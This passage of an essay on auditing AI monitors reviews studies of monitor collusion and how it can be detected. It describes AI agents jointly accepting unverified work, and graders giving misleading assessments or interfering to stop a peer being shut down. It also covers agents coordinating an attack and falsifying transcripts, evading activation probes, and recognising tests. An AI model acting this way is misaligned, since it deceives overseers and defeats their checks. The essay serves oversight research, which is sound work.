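While the reward continued, mutual acceptance returned faster when one of the old agents remained than when both agents were fresh. With one old agent, it returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 for fresh pairs, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. Fresh DeepSeek pairs always reached mutual acceptance within five episodes, so this measure could not show a faster return for them. When one agent already accepts, only the other has to start, so the faster return does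 not by itself show that one agent corrupted the other.

The newcomer's own acceptance rate is a better sign of influence. For GPT-6-Luna, it was 31 percent in a fresh pair and 40 percent beside an experienced partner, but the difference was not consistent across histories. For DeepSeek, it was 79 percent in both cases. It rose clearly only for Gemini, from 22 to 49 percent.

Multiplying the two agents' acceptance rates estimates how often they would have accepted each other's work if their verdicts were unrelated, which gives a rough check on whether the verdicts were linked. The estimates are about 30 percent of episodes for GPT-6-Luna, 78 percent for DeepSeek and 40 percent for Gemini. The observed figures were 33, 79 and 49 percent. Gemini again stands out, although its excess could partly reflect both agents becoming more lenient over the five episodes.

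### Loyalty, or a lower standard of proof

Cahyono also checked whether GPT-6-Luna agents that had fallen into mutual acceptance would do each other favours of other kinds. In one test, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was "no". All 60 answers were truthful, although the agents had accepted each other's work in 50 of 60 verdicts.

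In another test, one agent admitted that its answer might be wrong and added, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." The other agent accepted the wrong answer in only 2 of 27 cases. When the rule changed to one that agents could satisfy by quoting the last line of their test results, they followed it. Without messages, they accepted in 4 of 60 verdicts.

Agents could also bid points for their partner's complete log before reaching a verdict. Agents in established pairs bid 7.2 points on average, compared with 10.8 for fresh agents. But agents that had played for rewards and not yet accepted each other's work bid 6.8. The rewards had apparently led them to value the log less before any mutual approval had formed.

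For GPT-6-Luna, the evidence favours a learned belief that a summary is good enough. Each agent holds this belief separately, keeps it when paired with a new partner, and still reports truthfully what it has done. Under the definitions used here, two agents that reach the belief independently have converged, and calling their conduct collusion overstates it. The overseer is no better off, because unverified work still gets past both agents.

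The game's design further strengthens the innocent explanation. Every acceptance broke the rule, so an obedient agent had to reject a great deal of correct work. The instructions also told it to maximise its reward. People given such a rule would probably look for a workaround too, and Cahyono regards the first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation. Cahyono finds it harder to justify that agents kept accepting work after learning that the reward had stopped.

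The impossible rule is useful because fresh agents reject by default, which gives a clear baseline for later acceptances. Cahyono also tried two simulated markets, but fresh agents there did not compete by default, which made it impossible to tell persistence from inertia. The rule's impossibility does not explain every acceptance, because in *PROVE*'s version with a channel that could carry the logs, untrained agents still accepted without a complete log in 47.5 percent of verdicts. Some of those logs had arrived in a slightly different format, and a less strict check lowers the figure to 35 percent.

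An auditor who finds two monitors breaking the same rule should therefore first ask whether they could have done their job without breaking it. If they could not, both were likely to break it even if they had only converged, so the joint breach is weak evidence of coordination.

### Agreements that outlasted the chat

The belief in summaries does not explain the explicit agreements. Five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs began with one, while GPT-6-Luna formed none. Silently stopping the reward did not end mutual acceptance in a single episode for any of these nine pairs.

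Cahyono then deleted different parts of the agents' memory when the reward stopped. Removing past chat ended mutual acceptance in GPT-6-Luna, had no effect in DeepSeek, and reduced it to 45 percent in Gemini. Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still accepted each other's work in 96 percent of episodes (22 of 23), compared with 22 percent (11 of 50) for pairs that had begun with private relaxation. Cahyono suggests that the agents had restated their agreements elsewhere in memory, for example in the reasons they gave for their verdicts.

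That difference is striking, but it comes from comparing five pairs with ten. The experiment did not assign pairs to make an agreement or not, so the five may have differed in other ways, such as how firmly each agent had already relaxed the rule. The agreements may have made the habit more durable in Gemini, or pairs with a more durable habit may have been more likely to put it into words. In DeepSeek, both kinds of pair stayed at 100 percent.

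Monitors usually start to relax a rule in their private reflections, but deleting those reflections after the habit had formed had surprisingly little effect. Mutual acceptance was still 66 percent in GPT-6-Luna, 100 percent in DeepSeek and 90 percent in Gemini. By then the looser standard was apparently recorded elsewhere too, so an operator who deletes only the reflections may change very little.

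The Gemini agents quoted earlier agreed to accept work if its conclusions seemed reasonable, which lowered the standard of proof but did not commit them to passing bad work. This was still collusion as defined here, because they jointly set aside a check that the overseer had demanded. Cahyono tested lying and favours only on GPT-6-Luna, the one model that had made no agreements, so whether a pair that had made a deal would also lie to protect it remains untested.

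### Rewarding the evidence instead of the outcome

*PROVE* tests whether training can remove the habit while the agents keep their memory and receive the same misleading feedback. During training, each verdict earns a separate reward that the agents never see:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

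Without the log, rejecting is always better, no matter how often the partner is right. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection made without checking, so an agent cannot do best by rejecting everything. The training also rewards each message and reflection according to the verdicts it affects, and rewards agents separately for solving their own tasks. When the researchers left out the reward for solving tasks, agents became worse at them.

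After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, mutual acceptance fell from 65.0 to 1.0 percent of episodes, measured over all ten episodes of new task sequences. The agents solved 86.5 percent of their tasks, compared with 87.0 percent before training. When a complete log arrived, they accepted about 92 percent of the time, as they had before training, so they had not just learned to reject. Across both versions of the game, the share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25 to 70 percent.

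The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were wrong, but they responded with a reflection that relaxed the rule in 32 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the untrained model. After such a reflection, the trained model accepted without the log in the next episode 9 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the untrained model.

A trained agent also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained one, accepting without the log in 8.5 percent of its verdicts. Training one agent was enough to change its conduct, which fits the view that most of the problem lies in what each agent has learned on its own. The result comes from one model in one game, and the method needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "approve only after the tests pass" rather than "approve only if the design is sound."

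### Graders that protect the agent they grade

Monitors may also be lenient because a bad verdict would harm the agent under review. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in roles such as grading another AI agent, where doing the job faithfully would get that agent shut down. The instructions contained no request to protect the agent, only a description of the model's past dealings with it. All eight models sometimes protected it anyway, by giving misleading assessments or interfering with the shutdown. Rates of this behaviour reached 99 percent in some conditions. They were higher when the other agent had a record of cooperation, but the behaviour also occurred with uncooperative agents.

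Some models openly refused the task instead, and an overseer can notice a refusal far more easily than an inflated grade. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused tasks that would shut a peer down and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. In a separate experiment with four models, Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found that some overrode the shutdown decision, while others refused the task or complied fully.

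Two graders with this tendency could be lenient in the same cases without any contact. Suppose a low grade would lead to a shutdown in a tenth of all cases, and each grader independently inflates half of the grades in those cases and none elsewhere. Each then inflates 5 percent of grades overall. An auditor who ignored the stakes would expect both graders to inflate the same grade in 0.25 percent of cases but would find that they did so in 2.5 percent. The rate is ten times what the auditor expected, even though the graders' errors are unrelated within the high-stakes cases.

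In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, Rogelberg (2026) quotes the researchers' suggestion that the models might be motivated by a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Critics objected to the idea of solidarity. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai observes that the models learned from human data and that people tend to protect one another. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute thinks the study treats AI too much like a person, and would rather say that "models are just doing weird things". Others suspect that the models recognised the set-up as a test. Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome without implying a motive. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know the mechanism.

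The most useful evidence on solidarity comes from a replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026). In most scenarios, it found an effect in the same direction as the original study, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It then replaced the AI agent under review with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the employee received about as much protection as the AI agent. The experiment could have missed a modest difference, but strong loyalty to other AI systems should have produced a visible gap.

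A general reluctance to cause harm, shared by the monitors, would explain both results without coordination. An auditor can test for this reluctance by giving a monitor the same faulty work twice, once where a low grade leads to a shutdown and once where it leads only to a correction. If the monitor is lenient only when a shutdown is at stake, and is just as lenient when no second monitor is present, the stakes explain its leniency better than a deal between the monitors does.

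## What messages and internal activations reveal

Cartel investigators look for minutes, emails and meeting notes because firms have to communicate to reach an agreement, and these records may contain evidence of it. AI agents that talk to each other leave a similar record, and an operator can often keep all of it. But agents do not always do what they write. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion separately in agents' actions and messages, and the two measures often disagreed.

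### Measuring collusion in actions and in words

In their simulations, a team of agents divides up software tickets, hospital patients or meeting slots. The agents discuss the work, then each makes its choice. Because the scoring rule is known, the researchers can compare the result with the best one available:

loss = best possible team score − actual team score

Suppose three agents each take one of three jobs, and the team earns these points:

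| | Write documentation | Run tests | Fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent B | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Agent C | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The team earns the most, 6 + 8 + 7 = 21 points, if A fixes the bug, B runs the tests and C writes the documentation. If A and B privately agree to take the jobs they each do best, C has to fix the bug, and the team earns 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 points, 4 fewer.

A second measure, coalition advantage, shows which agents lose out. It is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those in it. An agent's regret here is the number of points it could have gained by changing only its own choice. A and B could have gained nothing, so their regret was 0. C could have written the documentation as well, for 7 points minus a penalty for duplicating A's work. If the penalty were 3, C would have earned 4 points instead of 1, so its regret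 would be 3. Coalition advantage would then be 3 − 0 = 3.

Neither number shows that A and B made a deal, because two selfish agents that chose first would produce the same result without communicating. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compared each team with the same team working without a private channel. They also had GPT-5.4 read the messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

### Plans that agents did not carry out

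The main experiment covered 19 models. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without hinting that they should collude. In another version, they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

| Models that showed | Private channel only | Channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| A rise of at least 1 point in the judge's rating | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

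Eleven of 19 is close to chance, since about half the models would show some rise if the channel had no effect. Across all 19, the channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19) and the judge's rating by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). The channel therefore changed what the agents wrote, but the experiment did not establish that it changed their actions. One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did show a gain in coalition advantage when the researchers ran it 50 times, but they had picked it because it stood out in the first round.

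Even the change in wording may not reflect collusion. In one private message, an agent suggested that the pair avoid duplicate tasks and "cover more ground", as a good colleague might. Mild coordination that could be normal cooperation scores 2 points on the judge's scale, so messages like this could account for a rise of half a point. A private channel also gives two agents more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

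People find these messages hard to classify too. Three annotators rated 36 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.76 on whether collusion had occurred, but only 0.51 on persuasion, deception or manipulation. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human consensus about as well as a single annotator did, but a smaller model gave lower ratings to the same kind of conversation. An auditor who compares ratings over time should therefore use the same judge throughout.

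Some agents planned to collude but then chose actions that did not serve the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents gained little from their plans even when they could choose before everyone else, and they passed up better options. In the hospital simulation, groups of ordinary departments often failed because they controlled too little, while groups that included the agent in charge of supplies succeeded more reliably. When a plan produces no results, the agents may therefore have intended to collude but lacked the competence or power to succeed.

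Competition law can punish a price-fixing agreement even if it fails. An auditor likewise has reason to act on a failed agreement between monitors, because the next attempt may succeed. But a written plan is not enough to show that collusion caused the monitors' shared misses. If two monitors agree in writing to pass every change shorter than 50 lines, the auditor should check whether they then pass more faulty short changes than before, and whether the increase disappears in runs without the message. More specific plans are easier to test this way.

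Reading the private channel can also stop a plan from working. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of agents to collude and had a model post a public report of any private deal it found. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Two incidents with a written record

In 2026 researchers documented two incidents in which written messages established that agents had coordinated. The agents were doing tasks rather than monitoring other systems, but an auditor of monitors would look for the same kind of evidence.

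The first is the July attack on Hugging Face, mentioned earlier, in which isolated agents built their own channels. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined OpenAI's records on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skill exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

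Without the messages, an investigator who saw hundreds of agents cheating in similar ways could have attributed it to convergence. The agents ran on a small number of models, and many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. Many had also started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another.

The messages rule that out. Agents asked each other for results by name, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent. To gather information for the group, some agents also ran experiments that risked failing their own task. Competition lawyers would call this conduct against self-interest, though the sacrifice was sometimes smaller than it looks, because recruiters sought out agents with little budget left. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score to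 lose and added "please honor commit".

Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board once the attack was under way, and that over 90 percent of them quickly joined in. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and took no part. Access to the board was therefore strong evidence of participation, but not proof. The European court held much the same about the Lithuanian travel agencies that received a message about discounts.

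The investigators could also read the agents' private reasoning, which gave evidence of motive. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Their main aim was to learn how the test was scored.

Written records can be false. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, the agents had made small falsifications, and at least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in altering their transcripts. When agents explained why, their aim was to fool an automated scorer, not a human investigator, and they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. Monitors that expected an audit might falsify records more thoroughly, so an auditor should keep a second copy of the logs where the monitors cannot write to it. The investigators were also missing a small fraction of the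 messages, and there were so many messages that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The second incident took place on a little-used German wiki between May and July. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and were answering timed questions by searching the web. At first they posted lists of useful links. From mid-June they addressed each other directly, asked for answers and pooled their results. On 20 June an agent described a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another reported using it. That sequence is much better evidence that one agent influenced another than the use of the same technique alone.

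The researchers who found the wiki posts could not see the agents' reasoning, so they are more cautious about motive than about coordination. They believe these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated.

The record was also scattered. Fortune (2026) reported in September that other researchers had traced the same group to text-sharing sites, where agents exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Neither set of messages went through a channel that its operator had provided for conversation, so an auditor who read only official channels would have missed both.

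### Reading activations with a probe

When messages are missing or coded, an auditor with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from these numbers. To build one for collusion, a researcher records activations from colluding and honest agents and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. The probe scores a new message by how far the model's activations on that message lie along that direction.

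Rose and colleagues trained probes on simulated committees in which some members had instructions to collude. They combined the agents' probe scores within each group, for example by taking the highest one or by checking whether two agents stood apart from the rest. Their benchmark, NARCBench, tests whether this method works in other situations, such as sabotaged code reviews and a game of blackjack. In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and tells its partner when to raise its bets, using a code that sounds like ordinary table talk and that the pair invents before each game.

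On each of four open models, the best method of probing internal activations scored an AUROC of between 0.99 and 1.00 at separating colluding blackjack games from honest ones. Models that read the conversation did badly. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding games, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, honest or not, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

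An auditor who has to choose one way of combining the scores in advance should expect lower results than these near-perfect ones, because no single way was best on every task. The probes were also trained on agents that followed an instruction to collude, and they transferred only partly when Rose and colleagues tested them on collusion that arose without one. In one of those test settings, agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

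### Agents that received the instruction and refused

In the committees used to train the probes, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the instruction and refused.

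The committees have three to eight members, all played by the open model Qwen3-14B. The members discuss a case in public for four rounds, then vote between a fair option, which the evidence supports, and a target option. Colluders receive a private instruction to steer the group towards the target without anyone noticing. If there are several colluders, they can also message each other privately. The researchers ran 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 in which a board reviews a faulty code change.

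A comparison between two groups can identify a cause only if the groups differ in nothing else that matters. Colluders differ from ordinary members in their instruction, their goal and their decision to act, so Mohsin and Rahman added groups that share some of these features:

| Group | What its members receive | What a detector may be responding to if it flags them |
|---|---|---|
| Honest coordinators | A private instruction with an honest purpose, and a private channel | Any private instruction or conversation |
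| Refusers | The colluders' instruction and invitation, plus a note that they have declined | The instruction to collude |
| Open advocates | A preference for the target, which they must disclose | Arguments for the target |
| Lone deceivers | The colluders' instruction, but no partners | Deception without coordination |
| Free choosers who refuse | The colluders' instruction, with the choice left to them | The instruction, since those who join receive the same text |

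A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). AcMAS, another published detector, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code is not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it from the description. Their version flagged 88 percent of colluders, 85 percent of refusers, 76 percent of honest coordinators and 19 percent of ordinary members.

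Colluders were easy to separate from ordinary members. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size reached an AUROC of 0.88. When the same approach was used to separate colluders from refusers, the AUROC fell to 0.54, which is close to chance.

The obvious fix is to train a new probe with refusers and the other lookalikes labelled as innocent. This probe caught 86 percent of collusion attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate and separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the refusers' text contained the note that they had declined, so the probe might have been detecting the note. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and ran the same public messages through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

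The probe was not trained on inputs with those parts missing, which could account for some of the drop. On code review and with two larger models, the AUROC after removal was between 0.75 and 0.80, so the size of the effect varies. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the text intact. The probe flagged 59 percent of the colluders that made no private deal and did not vote for the target, compared with 90 percent of those that did act. Most, but not all, of the signal came from the instruction.

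Such a probe could still alert an operator to an instruction that an attacker has hidden in the material a monitor reads. But an auditor could not treat the alert as proof that the monitor had obeyed the instruction.

### Votes and public arguments

Mohsin and Rahman found a second problem, which is that detectors can look much better when researchers score them after the vote. In their committees, an attempt at collusion succeeds when every colluder votes for the target, so a successful attempt always contains votes that honest groups rarely cast. A rule that only checks for such a vote reaches an AUROC of 0.99 without detecting anything about coordination, and it finds nothing before the vote. Two language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

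The same mistake is easy to make with planted faults. If an auditor records activations after two monitors have approved faulty code, a probe trained on them may detect only the approval, which would also appear in two monitors that share a blind spot. The auditor should record activations before the verdict and include attempts that failed.

Comparisons with text readers can also mislead, because the public record often contained too little evidence for any reader to find. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Most of these silent attempts failed, but they made up 19 percent of the successful ones. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option every member had favoured in every round, and it caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

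When colluders did speak up, they could sound independent. In one discussion of flaws in voting software, two members agreed in private to play down the risk. One of them then called the vendor's preferred option "technically and operationally prudent". An auditor reading only the public discussion would have seen an ordinary professional judgement.

### What remains without the instruction

To test whether activations also reflect the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe only on free choosers. Those who joined and those who refused had received the same text, so the probe could not use the instruction to separate them. It told them apart on new cases with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers removed the instruction from the main committees, this probe also kept more of its accuracy than the other probe, scoring 0.73 against 0.61.

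It is still weak as an alarm. The best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, so it seems to respond partly to private agreement, whatever the purpose. Training it on more examples did not help.

A further test used no instruction. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders that had acted, with the instruction deleted, and another on replies from honest coordinators. In a pilot, agents running on the first copy voted for the target 96 percent of the time, and those on the second never did. The probe trained on instructed colluders separated the two groups of agents with an AUROC of 0.995, and the one trained on free choices scored 0.93. On messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public, the probes scored 0.99 and 0.89, respectively.

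These results show that a probe can detect more than an instruction in the text, but again, high AUROCs did not guarantee reliable alarms. At the alarm threshold from the main experiment, the first probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21 percent of the groups trained on honest replies. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the groups with the goal. Training on the colluders' replies may also have taught the model their style, and the probes may have detected that style instead of a goal.

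The model seems to use the direction that the first probe detects. When Mohsin and Rahman erased it from the colluders' activations as they wrote, the success rate of collusion attempts fell from 41 to 26 percent, while erasing a random direction did not lower the rate. Adding the direction to refusers did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the direction probably reflects an active goal that the agent has not refused, and that the decision to act is a smaller part of the signal.

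### From simulated committees to monitors

All this evidence comes from short simulated discussions between open models much smaller than the strongest current ones, and one person wrote all the scenarios that Mohsin and Rahman added. Probes also require access to every agent's activations. The developer has this access, but a customer using the model over the internet usually does not.

An auditor would have to reset the probe's threshold for each task, using honest examples of that task, because the false alarm rate changes between tasks. A threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on committees gave 2.5 percent on code reviews, and one set on code reviews gave 4 percent on committees. Agents can also lower their probe scores. When the researchers told all the agents about the probe and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 55 percent, although resetting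 the threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not test agents trained to evade a probe.

The most relevant test for monitors used Shi and colleagues' records of agents that came to approve each other's work without any instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on these records, with an AUROC of 0.50. A classifier that counted words reached 0.89, because the agents had openly discussed what they were doing. For monitors that talk freely, it is therefore better to start by reading their messages. But text readers failed in the blackjack games, where the agents communicated in code and the probes worked.

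None of these experiments included agents that made the same mistake because of a shared blind spot. A probe could in principle help by showing whether a monitor recognised a fault before passing it. The auditor could train the probe on faults the monitor catches and faults it misses when working alone. If the probe indicated that both monitors had recognised a fault they passed, a blind spot would be an unlikely explanation. This would still not show that they had coordinated, because each could have decided to stay silent for its own reasons.

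## Putting the evidence together in an audit

When an auditor finds that two monitors missed the same 60 of 1,000 planted faults, the order of the next tests matters because some tests change the monitors. Clearing a monitor's memory, for example, destroys any evidence it held. The auditor should therefore first save the logs, the notes and the exact model versions. An audit can use only what was logged, so Idowu and colleagues advise operators to record messages, tool calls and every use of shared memory from the start.

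A saved copy also lets the auditor resume the same pair's history many times, changing one condition each time, as Cahyono did, without changing the live pair. No cartel investigator can run this kind of test.

Suppose that differences in difficulty explain 28 of the 60 shared misses, as in case B. The auditor then runs copies of both monitors alone, with empty memories and no view of each other's verdicts. If they still share about 60 misses, interaction between the monitors isn't needed to explain the overlap. If they share 48, about 12 misses seem to depend on their working together. One run apart and one together cannot establish this, because luck could easily produce a difference of ten misses. Averaging ten runs of each would reduce the effect of luck to about three misses.

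### What each explanation predicts

If the two monitors' errors were unrelated, they would share about 10 misses, so the excess is about 50. The table shows what should happen to this excess after each change. It assumes that the common cause is item difficulty or a blind spot from training, and that any coordination developed while the two monitors worked together. An asterisk marks a prediction that matches another in the same row.

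| Change | Common cause | Tacit coordination | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for difficulty | Shrinks or disappears | Persists* | Persists* |
| Swap in a fresh partner of the same model | Persists | Falls* | Falls* |
| Wipe both memories | Persists | Falls* | Falls* |
| Remove the reward, keep the memories | Persists* | Persists for a while* | Persists for a while* |
| Repair an unworkable rule | Persists | Falls if the pair was only working around the rule* | Falls if the pair was only working around the rule* |
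| Substitute a different model | Falls partly* | Falls, may return* | Falls, may return* |

None of the six changes separates tacit coordination from agreement, so the auditor needs the messages to tell them apart. The auditor can, for example, delete a suspected proposal from a copy of the pair's history and see whether the number of shared misses falls, although the agents may have restated the terms elsewhere in memory.

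Removing the reward and substituting a different model are the least informative changes, because all three explanations predict roughly the same result. They are also the changes an operator is likely to try first.

The rows on partners, memory, reward and rules rest largely on Cahyono's experiments. None of the pairs in those experiments had a known blind spot, so most of the common-cause column is based on reasoning rather than observation.

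The predictions also fail in some foreseeable cases. If two monitors coordinate only on doubtful items, adjusting for difficulty can remove their excess agreement and hide the coordination. If they learned to coordinate in training, they will still do so after a partner is replaced or their memory is cleared, just as a blind spot would persist.

An auditor can make the opposite mistake when a common cause is stored in the monitors' memory. Two monitors may each have learned from the same feedback that approving work without checking it is rewarded. Replacing one of them with a monitor that hasn't had that feedback reduces the shared misses, even though the original two never coordinated. The auditor should therefore also count the remaining monitor's own misses. If it keeps passing the same faults whoever its partner is, the partner probably did not matter.

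Announcing the swap also helps. In Cahyono's main experiment, the newcomer took over its predecessor's name and neither agent was told about the change. A monitor that had made a deal might go on honouring it because it had not noticed its partner was gone.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 pairs of monitors and 100 of the pairs collude. This 1 percent share is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true share. Mohsin and Rahman's best probe for an agent's own decision caught 45 percent of collusion attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would flag 45 colluding pairs and 99 pairs that were not colluding. About 31 percent of the flagged pairs (45 of 144) would therefore be colluding.

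The rebuilt AcMAS detector flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of the agents that refused to collude. If 100 of 10,000 pairs were colluding and every innocent pair resembled the refusers, the detector would flag 88 colluding pairs and 8,415 innocent ones, so the probability that a flagged pair was guilty would still be about 1 percent. If the innocent pairs instead resembled ordinary agents, which the detector flagged 19 percent of the time, that probability would rise to about 4.5 percent. These calculations are only illustrative, because the detector's rates are for single agents rather than pairs.

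When 1 percent of pairs collude, a pair flagged by a test with a 1 percent false-alarm rate has at most about an even chance of being guilty. A probe in Rose and colleagues' blackjack games caught every colluding game at that false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 pairs, a probe that performed as well would flag all 100 guilty pairs and 99 innocent ones.

A stricter threshold helps more than a higher detection rate. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe still caught 24 percent of attempts. It would flag 24 of the 100 colluding pairs and about 10 innocent ones, so a flagged pair would have about a 71 percent chance of being guilty, but 76 colluding pairs would escape. The false-alarm rate is imprecise because it corresponds to only about four false alarms among 3,894 innocent discussions.

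The assumed share of colluding pairs matters as much as the test. The probe catches 45 percent of colluding pairs and falsely flags 1 percent of innocent ones, so a flagged pair is 83 percent likely to be colluding if one pair in ten colludes, and 4 percent likely if one in 1,000 does. An operator who rewards monitors for agreeing and lets them keep a long shared memory should assume a higher share than one who runs them in isolation. The 60 shared misses add little evidence of collusion, because innocent pairs from the same model family often share that many.

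### Why two flags may be worth little more than one

If two tests each caught 45 percent of colluding pairs and flagged 1 percent of innocent ones, and their errors were unrelated, both would flag about 20 guilty pairs and 1 innocent pair. Two flags would then mean a 95 percent probability of guilt. Auditors reach this figure by multiplying the two likelihood ratios, but that is valid only if the second test's errors don't depend on the first's. The correct value of the second flag is

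P(second test flags, if guilty and already flagged) ÷ P(second test flags, if innocent and already flagged)

Suppose both tests respond to an instruction to collude that an attacker has hidden in the code under review. Monitors that read the instruction will tend to set off both tests even if they ignore it. If the second test flags 80 percent of the guilty pairs that the first test flagged, and half of the innocent pairs that the first test flagged, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6. It raises the probability of guilt from 31 percent to 42 percent, instead of to 95 percent.

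Both the published probe and the rebuilt AcMAS detector have this weakness, so using them together would be a poor way to confirm a suspicion. It would be better to combine a probe with a test such as a change of partner, which fails for other reasons.

Rose and colleagues conclude that a single reading at a strict threshold is not enough to detect the kind of collusion their committees practised. *RAILS* (2026) applies a similar principle in its proposed clearing system for trade between AI agents. The system is meant to use patterns across many jobs, rather than single events, to catch verifiers that lie about which evidence they consulted. Repetition removes false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by a lasting feature of an innocent pair.

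### Monitors that suspect a test

A planted fault is informative only if monitors treat it as they treat ordinary work. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The report found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

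AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Many current systems use models of this kind as monitors, and those monitors may also consider whether they are being evaluated during an audit.

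A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used readings of the model's internal states and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, an auditor can't correct a test result for it.

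Planted tests could provide much weaker evidence if colluding pairs can recognise them. Suppose a colluding pair would fail a planted test 80 percent of the time and an innocent pair 5 percent. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.21 for collusion, which is good evidence of innocence. If the colluding pair recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those, it fails only 8 percent of the time. The ratio for a pass rises to 0.97, which is almost no evidence of innocence. A failure also becomes weaker evidence of collusion, because its ratio drops from 16 to 1.6.

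A failure may still be serious in its own right. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an AISI test in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An auditor should be equally slow to excuse a monitor because its reasoning mentions one.

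A monitor's suspicion that it is being tested can even help to separate the explanations, since a monitor with a true blind spot will miss the fault either way. The auditor can plant the same kinds of fault in obviously artificial items and in items copied from real work. If the monitors share far fewer misses on the artificial items, they can evidently recognise such faults, so a blind spot does not explain their shared misses on the realistic items. This does not prove collusion, however, because the monitors might work harder on anything that looks like a test.

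Realistic planted items are hard to make. In earlier work on sabotage, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to. An auditor can check whether planted items look real by asking a separate copy of the monitor to sort them from real ones. If the copy does no better than guessing, the monitors probably can't tell them apart either.

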